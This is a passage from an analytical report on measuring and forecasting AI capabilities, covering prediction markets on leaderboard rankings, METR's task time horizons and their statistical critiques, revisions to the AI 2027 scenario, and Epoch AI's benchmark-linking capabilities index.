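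The definition of a model can also affect the result. *Best AI model on August 31*, a 2026 contract on individual models, listed two settings of the same Claude model as competitors. The settings differed in how much computation the model used on each answer. Traders gave one a 53% chance of winning and the other about 45%, so most of the uncertainty was about which setting would win rather than which company.

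### What the end-of-2026 price predicts

Polymarket's contract for the end of 2026 will use the text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December, with style control off. In June 2026 traders gave Anthropic a 67% chance, Google 15% and OpenAI 11%. By late July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* listed Google at 12 cents and OpenAI at 9.

Taken literally, 67% was the chance that an Anthropic model would top one table of voters' preferences at one moment. It is a forecast about the most capable AI only if the voters' favourite in December is also the most capable model. Traders had no reason to consider whether it would be, because the contract pays the same either way. If the ranking became permanently unavailable, Polymarket would use "another resolution source", which the rules do not name. The closure of Papers With Code shows that this is possible.

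The June price also seems to contain little information beyond who was already ahead. In mid-August 2026, with about two weeks left, Orrery's *Will SpaceXAI have the best AI model at the end of August* listed Anthropic at 97 cents. That implies a 3% chance of losing the lead in half a month, or about 6% a month. At that rate, Anthropic would have a 65% to 69% chance of still being first after the six or seven months from June to the end of December. This is almost exactly the June price, so traders could have arrived at it by assuming a constant risk of Anthropic being overtaken, without any view about particular future models.

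Earlier long-dated prices also followed the current leader. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* describes a Kalshi contract on which company would lead at the end of 2025. It opened in November 2024 with OpenAI as the favourite. In March 2025, around the release of Grok-3, xAI's chance rose to 35% for two weeks. Google gradually overtook both, and at the end of the year it led the ranking with style control on. In December 2025 traders expected Google to win 2026 as well, but six months later they strongly favoured Anthropic. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes the same succession across the industry, from OpenAI in the autumn to Google and then to Anthropic by spring.

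Only 89 traders had helped set the June 2026 price of the end-of-2026 contract, exchanging about $10,000, compared with 1,747 traders and $1 million on the "top" contract for the end of June. The smallest prices are especially hard to interpret. Microsoft was priced at 1 cent, but even a trader who was certain it would lose had little reason to bet against it, because doing so would earn only about 1% and tie up money until January.

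### The ranking in late 2026

Chen and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the ranking was still widely cited as a measure of quality, but they trust its comparisons more than its absolute verdicts. They recommend that platforms keep some unchanged models as reference points. When they used votes on other models to correct for the voters' rising standards, the average monthly increase in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. They also cite work from 2026 showing that removing a handful of votes can change which model comes first.

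Competitors have questioned whether the voters are typical. The data company Scale AI launched a voting system in September 2025 with separate rankings for different regions, professions and age groups. Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) contrasts Scale's contributors with those of other platforms, who are mostly technology enthusiasts. If two groups of voters prefer different models, the model ranked as "the best AI" can change when the mix of voters changes.

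The text ranking also covers a narrow kind of use. In the data up to January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns and answers averaged 269 tokens, or roughly 200 words. Singh and colleagues note that the site did not accept requests longer than 12,000 characters. Developers now sell models that work alone on a task for hours, and a preference between two short answers is weak evidence of which model would complete such a task.

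## Task length as the measure, and its extrapolation, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 developers were selling AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line and keep working until they finish a task or give up. The best-known test of agents was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. For each problem, the agent receives a written report of a fault and the project's code from before programmers fixed it. The agent has to find the cause and edit the code, and it solves the problem only if the edited code passes all of a set of tests that the agent has not seen.

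The best score was about 64% in April 2025, when Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years. In the scenario, the score reached 85% by the end of August. That month, a reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the best model was at 75%. This was an ordinary forecast error, an overestimate of the pace.

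The test did not last much longer as a way to identify the best model. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in early 2026 because of its faulty checks and contamination. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also links to a finding that many of the fixes that pass the checks would not be good enough to merge into the project.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing tasks by how long they take people. Its measure, the time horizon, is the human completion time of tasks that a model completes with a stated probability. Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon shows how large a task an agent can handle and has no maximum. Models from 2019 and 2025 can be plotted on the same chart.

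The original version used 170 tasks, nearly all from three sets:

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Writing a script that converts data from one format to another |
| RE-Bench | 7 | About 8 hours | Open-ended engineering for machine-learning research |

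The very short tasks are there because models released before 2023 could do almost nothing else.

METR timed people with relevant skills on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. Where METR had no usable times, it used estimates. AI agents then attempted each task several times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

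Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the formula as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

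Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 36% of two-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. "GPT-5's time horizon" could therefore mean either of two numbers that differ more than fivefold.

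METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that were roughly two hours long, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. The horizon also isn't the time an agent can work unattended, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

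### The seven-month doubling

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Over that period, frontier models' horizon doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend, they expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

Such a forecast depends more on the doubling time than on the accuracy of the measured horizons. Getting from 50 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.6 doublings. At seven months each, that is 54 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025, or August 2029. If each doubling takes only four months, the date moves to September 2027. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the forecast date would be 3.3 doublings later, or about two years at seven months each.

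Kwa and colleagues also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, which comes with estimates of how long its problems take people. Horizons on that test doubled in under three months. They suspect that the estimates are too low for the easier problems, which would make early models' horizons look too short and so exaggerate the growth. They also scored their own tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

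In another check, agents worked on real faults in METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these faults as the code's maintainers did, and the agents' results matched their measured horizons only when METR used the contractors' times. METR therefore tells readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. An expert who already knows the project would be much faster.

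### Three versions of the suite

By early 2026 METR had changed the suite once, and it changed it again that November:

| | Version 1.0 (March 2025) | Version 1.1 (January 2026) | Update of 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 | Adds much longer and more open-ended tasks |
| Doubling time | 7 months, from 2019 | About 4 months for recent models | About 3.6 months |
| A leading model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 50 minutes | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours | GPT-6 Astra, about a working week |

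The doubling times are not directly comparable, because the first is an average over six years and the others describe recent models. Growth had already sped up on the first version of the suite. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had expected even faster progress, and had thought an eight-hour horizon was plausible by August 2025.

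Version 1.1 expanded HCAST from 97 tasks to 157, mainly to include more long ones, and removed tasks that METR had found to be flawed. It also changed the measured time horizons of unchanged models (one 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from nine minutes to four). The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. Tenfold growth per year means doubling every 3.6 months, the same as the November 2026 figure, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

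Within weeks, the new version had almost too few hard tasks left to measure the best models. The 95% confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 14.5 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 12 hours on 3 March after correcting an error in its curve fitting. A forecasting question on whether any model would pass 14 hours could have resolved "yes" on 1 March and "no" three days later.

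METR's note from that month shows how much the result also depended on the choice of tasks. About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could train on them. Leaving these out barely changed most models' horizons but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few RE-Bench tasks. On one of them, the previous Claude model had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

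Better performance on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon because of how the curve is fitted. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When METR recalculated its horizon as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A logistic curve can account for failures on easy tasks only by being shallow. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so it crosses 80% at a longer task length and 50% at a shorter one.

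In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Forecasters then had to decide how to treat the best models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an October paper on the software business, follows METR in excluding models above 16 hours from the trend. It then extends the trend to a working year of 2,000 hours, seven doublings beyond the longest horizon it includes. The paper's published ranges reflect differences between the models but not uncertainty about METR's tasks.

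In August 2026 the results page also had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and METR warned readers not to treat the page as a full record of the most capable models. Someone who forecasts "the longest horizon METR has published" is therefore partly forecasting which models METR will have time to test.

### The November 2026 update

METR extended the range in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons still double about every 3.6 months.

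This is close to the value extrapolated from the earlier readings. Growth at that rate from 12 hours in February 2026 gives 46 hours in September, when OpenAI released Astra. But the agreement is weak evidence for the trend, because extrapolating from the February interval of 5.3 to 66 hours gives a range of 20 to about 250 hours. The new reading is also beyond the 30-hour limit of the older suite, so it depends heavily on the added tasks. The lengths of those tasks are harder to establish, since timing several experts on week-long tasks costs far more than timing them on one-hour tasks.

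The update also included work that needs judgment and that a program cannot easily check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

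The difference probably comes from how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works well in programming and mathematics because a program can check thousands of attempts and reward the correct ones. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as when a researcher chooses what to study next. The 3.6-month doubling applies to tasks that a program can check. Extending it to all of AI research assumes that judgment will improve at a similar rate, and the two tests provide no trend for estimating that rate.

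### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year, which would give a little under 20 hours by December. Recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

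Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already looked much too low. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR had measured its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take the implied doubling time of two months literally, because the interval around METR's estimate ran from almost no improvement over Opus 4.5 to a 13-fold one. She gave more weight to the 14 long tasks that the model had solved, and to agents that had written a C compiler or converted a large game to run on a different system, projects that would take people weeks or months. Her new guess was that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

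Astra's result of about 40 hours, a working week, is well above the forecaster's January median and roughly equal to her 80th percentile. Her March guess may turn out slightly too high for public models. Going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or almost five months at the latest rate, which would put a 100-hour model in early 2027. An unreleased model could already have reached 100 hours.

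METR also changed its task suite after Cotra made her forecast, introducing version 1.1 two weeks later and updating the suite again in November. Most of the miss is probably ordinary error, because she had expected a doubling roughly every six months. But "24 hours" on the January 2026 suite is not exactly the same threshold as on the November suite, and the old suite could not have settled a question about anything longer than 16 hours.

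### *AI 2027* and its revisions

*AI 2027* had also extended METR's trend, but it assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last. Suppose, as an invented example, that the horizon is one hour and the next doubling takes four months. Reaching about 2,000 hours, a working year, takes 11 doublings. That is 44 months if every doubling takes four months, but 27 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, the total time for any number of doublings never exceeds 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite at that point.

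In a January note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) accepts that growth in task length must eventually become faster than exponential if a general AI able to complete tasks of any length is coming, because such an AI would have an infinite horizon. But METR found little data to show how much faster. For models released up to March 2025, it had found that a simple exponential fitted better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

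The scenario's accelerating curve soon ran ahead of the measurements. According to a reader in tdo's thread, it had an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. In February 2026 Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked the scenario's numerical predictions and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the jump from fully automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario places within 2027, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. (The authors have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for general AI and that their median dates were somewhat later.)

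The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, also uses horizons to forecast automated programming, the point at which a leading company would sooner give up its human engineers than its coding AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Much of the change came from data, as Version 1.1 had a steeper trend and new models had continued it. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

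Another reason was that Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought the milestone would require from three years to one. The definition of the milestone stayed the same, but the horizon used to indicate it fell by a factor of three. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier, though this is only a rough estimate because the group's model first converts horizons into effective compute. Lowering the requirement is a form of target drift. It resembles Barnett's discovery that a high MATH score proved less than he had thought, except that a shorter horizon now seemed to be enough.

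By August the group had lost some confidence in the measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls it serviceable but lists two "huge weaknesses". The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated programming, or whether any finite horizon does. The second is that people who disagree about how fast horizon growth will accelerate get vastly different dates from the same data. The group added two other ways to estimate when programming will be automated, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies and the other on those companies' revenue. These changed the forecast only slightly.

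A larger revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had just estimated, in a heavily redacted report, that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that this puts the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

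In the same year, the group found reality behind the scenario on its numerical predictions and ahead of it on the speed of AI research. These findings are compatible because they use different measures. The milestones also differ, since an AI that can replace a company's programmers cannot necessarily replace its researchers. The move from "mid-2028" in April to "2027" in November is therefore not simply a new date for the same milestone.

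### Whether equal steps on the chart are equal

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as the one from 30 minutes to five hours. A reader who treats them as equal amounts of progress is assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, $f$, that all the models share:

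$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1 - p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The ability of model $j$ is $\alpha_j$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. A fuller version also estimates the difficulty of each task from the models' results. It accounts for the fact that one model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. They did in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

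The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is therefore not much harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes, so a small gain in ability greatly lengthens a model's horizon in that range. On METR's chart, going from 4 minutes to 15 represents more than a year of progress at the original seven-month rate, but Nguyen and Fithian find that two models at those horizons differ little in their chance of success at any task length. Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach on all 12 scores they used, and some of their horizon estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals.

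This weakens the horizon as an interval scale but undermines the trend less than one might expect. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled and plotted the models' estimated abilities, $\alpha_j$, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's straight-line method had in effect tracked ability, even where its estimates in minutes were off. The chart may therefore be a better guide to the pace of progress than to the length of task a particular model can complete, and forecasts such as "one working month by 2029" depend on both.

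Some critics think the steady trend is a product of the method. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to land on the line, especially as METR mostly tests models it expects to be at the frontier and developers are trying to improve on this kind of task. According to Nguyen and Fithian's account of the method, however, METR fits the curves without using release dates, so the formula cannot make horizons grow at a particular rate. The criticism about developers is harder to dismiss, because if they concentrate on self-contained programming tasks, horizons on those tasks could grow faster than ability elsewhere. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related objection using company data that show much shorter horizons in real research work.

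The choice of curve matters most for reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Success then halves with every additional $h$ of task length:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under the half-life rule, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas METR measured about a fifth. The gap widens as required reliability rises. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the half-life rule gives a 99% horizon of 35 minutes, and the logistic curve with a $\beta$ of 0.86 gives 12 minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared both kinds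 of curve on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two curves ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude, but the paper treats those horizons as summaries of one test that depend on the chosen problems and human times.

### Errors in the human times

Every horizon also depends on METR's estimates of how long its tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths in version 1.1 come from an expert's judgment, because METR had no valid timings for those tasks. METR estimates that 80% of such judgments are within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three.

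These errors do not simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are probably those whose lengths METR overestimated most. This makes the best models' horizons too long. METR's rough correction would reduce them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Excluding failed attempts may have the opposite effect, by making the recorded times too short. Only 286 of the 558 timed attempts on HCAST tasks in the original study succeeded, and METR averages only the successful times. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished.

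*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on 29 November, carried this uncertainty through to the final results. Including the failed attempts made horizons 28% to 47% longer. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

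If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor. On a logarithmic chart, this raises the whole line without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the latest doubling rate it shifts the date of any milestone by about four months. A project's own maintainers are 5 to 18 times faster, so using their times would delay a milestone by 8 to 15 months.

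An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The times recorded for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easier tasks. This would understate recent models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data on who attempted which task, which is needed to test this.

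### Very long tasks

Extending the trend to months and years also assumes that human time still measures difficulty for tasks that long. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight part of their curve should continue past the longest tasks in the data. The curve could become steep, so that large gains in ability would barely raise the horizon, or flat, as it is between 2 and 30 minutes.

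Cotra gives a reason to expect difficulty to level off as tasks get longer. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, because each step depends on the last. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide. A month-long project often benefits from being split up, and people nearly always divide a project of several years among a team. There may therefore be very few year-long tasks that are as hard to divide as a one-hour bug fix. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the work.

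Cotra doubts this would fully work. Team members benefit from understanding the whole project, and it might take two months just to divide six months of work so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding. But agents are cheap to run and will do tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed plans and records than people do. She therefore thinks the approach could succeed on a surprisingly large class of software projects.

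METR's own definition leads to a similar difficulty. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at once. By the same rule, a month-long project that divides neatly into separate two-day pieces is a collection of two-day tasks. METR may therefore find fewer qualifying tasks as it looks for longer ones. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would need, which would shorten the recorded length of any project that divides well. A forecast of a one-year horizon would then refer to a much harder project than it does now.

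The meaning of a several-year horizon is also unclear. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager, or would have to do the project with no help. None of the tasks in its suite had the agent talk to a person along the way, so METR concluded that the question had no right answer.

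## Putting successive benchmarks on one scale

METR kept its trend going by adding longer tasks to one suite. Epoch AI has tried a more general approach, combining scores from many old and new tests into a single scale. This relies on linking, which uses models or items common to two tests to express the scores of one on the scale of the other. If it works, a forecaster doesn't have to guess which test people will use in 2028.

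*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 tests. Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product.

### How shared models link two tests

The method gives each model a capability, $C$, and each test a difficulty, $D$, and a slope, $a$. The model's expected score on the test is

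$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

The same logistic curve applies to a whole test instead of a single task, so a model whose ability matches the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends mainly on how much the questions vary in difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test with questions of similar difficulty has a steep slope because it is very sensitive to differences in ability near that level and to little else. A test that mixes easy and hard questions covers a wider range of ability less precisely.

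To get from a score $s$ back to capability, the formula becomes

$$C - D = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Suppose the slope $a$ is 1. A model that scores 88% is about two units above the test's difficulty, and one that scores 27% is about one unit below it, so the two models are about three units apart. If the slope were 2, the same scores would put them about 1.5 units apart.

An invented example with two tests, both with a slope of 1, shows how linking works:

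| Model | Old test | New test | Capability, counted from the old test's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | Not tested | −1 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| C | Not tested | 88% | 4 |

Model B took both tests. Its ability is two units above the difficulty of the old test and level with that of the new test, so the new test is two units harder. Model C is two units above the new test and therefore four above the old one, where it would score about 98%. A and C are five units apart, although they took no test in common.

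Nobody knows the slopes in advance, and one shared model is not enough to find them, so Ho and colleagues estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together, choosing the values that best fit all the recorded scores. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They left out models with scores on three tests or fewer, because such models do little to connect one test with another.

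As with Arena scores, the scale's zero is arbitrary. So is its unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes changes no predicted score. The paper fixes both by giving WinoGrande, the collection of common-sense sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 points.

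One number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on tests with more than 40 recorded scores. It does worse with models that have unusual strengths. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models fell short of theirs on GeoBench, which uses images.

Putting benchmarks on one scale is harder when the scale includes people. According to *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single score can't represent both patterns, so the post uses four. A forecast that AI will reach "human level" on the ordinary single-number index would have no clear threshold.

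### A trend of 0.55 units a year

The calculation uses no release dates, so it does not force capability to rise steadily over time. Yet among models that set a record when they came out, from 2023 onwards, capability rose along a fairly straight line at 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65). When Ho and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of tests, the median rate was 0.54, so the trend does not come from a handful of unusual tests.

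Extending the line for three years gave a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. The paper calls this a naive forecast because it ignores whatever causes the trend. Developers might run short of computing power, or AI might speed up its own development. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42 and the forecast to about 3.8, a difference of more than a year's progress.

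The forecast has done well so far. Its rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year on the public index, which would take the index from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 164 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra, released that September, a score of 166. At the same rate, the index would reach about 190 in October 2028.

A score of 190 says nothing about what such a model could do. To make the scale easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons and found a close fit ($R^2 = 0.85$):

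$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69C - 4.58}$$

A gain of 0.55 units per year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually, doubling it about every four months. The paper converts its 2028 forecast into a horizon of 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30. These seem to be calendar weeks of 168 hours, because the formula gives about 2,800 hours for a capability of 4.5. METR counts hours of human work, so the same forecast is about 70 working weeks of 40 hours. Reading "17 weeks" as working time would understate the forecast by a factor of four, or about eight months of progress.

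### Where the units come from

The most detailed criticism of the index is *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026), which Gregory Lewis wrote as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought. Lewis accepts that the index puts models in roughly the right order, but argues that it is not an interval scale because the assumed curve, rather than the data, determines the size of its units.

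Ho and colleagues' own check supports this. They replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well ($R^2$ of 0.868, compared with 0.864). But the two shapes give different distances:

| Improvement on one test | Logistic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 88% to 98% | 1.9 | 0.4 |

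The first improvement is set to 1 in both columns of the table. Going from 88% to 98% is nearly twice as large an advance as going from 27% to 50% with the logistic curve, but less than half as large with the straight line.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in practice. Models that score near the top of one test usually score in the middle of a harder one, where the two curves nearly agree. He also found that index scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of either looks much the same.

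He is more worried about the assumption that every test follows the same curve, only shifted and stretched. Test makers choose questions that separate current models, so the tests change along with the models. Suppose AI progress slowed while each new test was only slightly harder than the last and covered a narrower range of ability. Scores on each new test would still climb quickly, and progress could look steady. The calculation estimates a slope for every test, so it can detect this, but only if all the tests share one shape. Without that assumption, the scores give the order of the models but little information about the distances between them.

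Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in index points. When the index launched, for instance, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth on the index and exponential growth in the time horizon can describe the same progress.

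Lewis argues that the apparent size of a step in capability depends heavily on the choice of axis. The measured time horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If minutes were the true unit of capability, that step would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which he finds absurd. The index avoids that conclusion, but it puts the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit and the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at only 0.6, although many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that the early scores are unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the units don't measure impressiveness.

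His argument is convincing about the units, and a reader replied that almost everyone who works on these measures agrees with it. It affects some forecasts more than others. Rescaling the index without changing the order of the models doesn't change the date on which a new model first matches an old one, so the forecast that "a freely downloadable model will match GPT-5 on the index by December 2026" doesn't depend on the units. The extrapolation to 2028 does, because a line that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. A year of accurate predictions is some evidence that the line is useful, but it cannot show that a one-point gain represents the same increase in ability at 190 as at 150.

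### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Claims about acceleration depend even more on the units. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate at about 8 index points a year before that month and 15 after. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's horizons also accelerated, by 40% in October 2024, and that both changes roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

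The original method for finding such a bend often gave false alarms. When Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6. The change in 2024 also fell just short of the twofold increase they had set as their threshold.

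The scores behind the earlier rate are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives the first version of GPT-4 a score of 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. That interval is 18 points wide, equal to more than two years of progress at the pre-2024 rate. The interval for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is only eight points wide.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each data set and checked how well they predicted the later part. On the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did better than a single line, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

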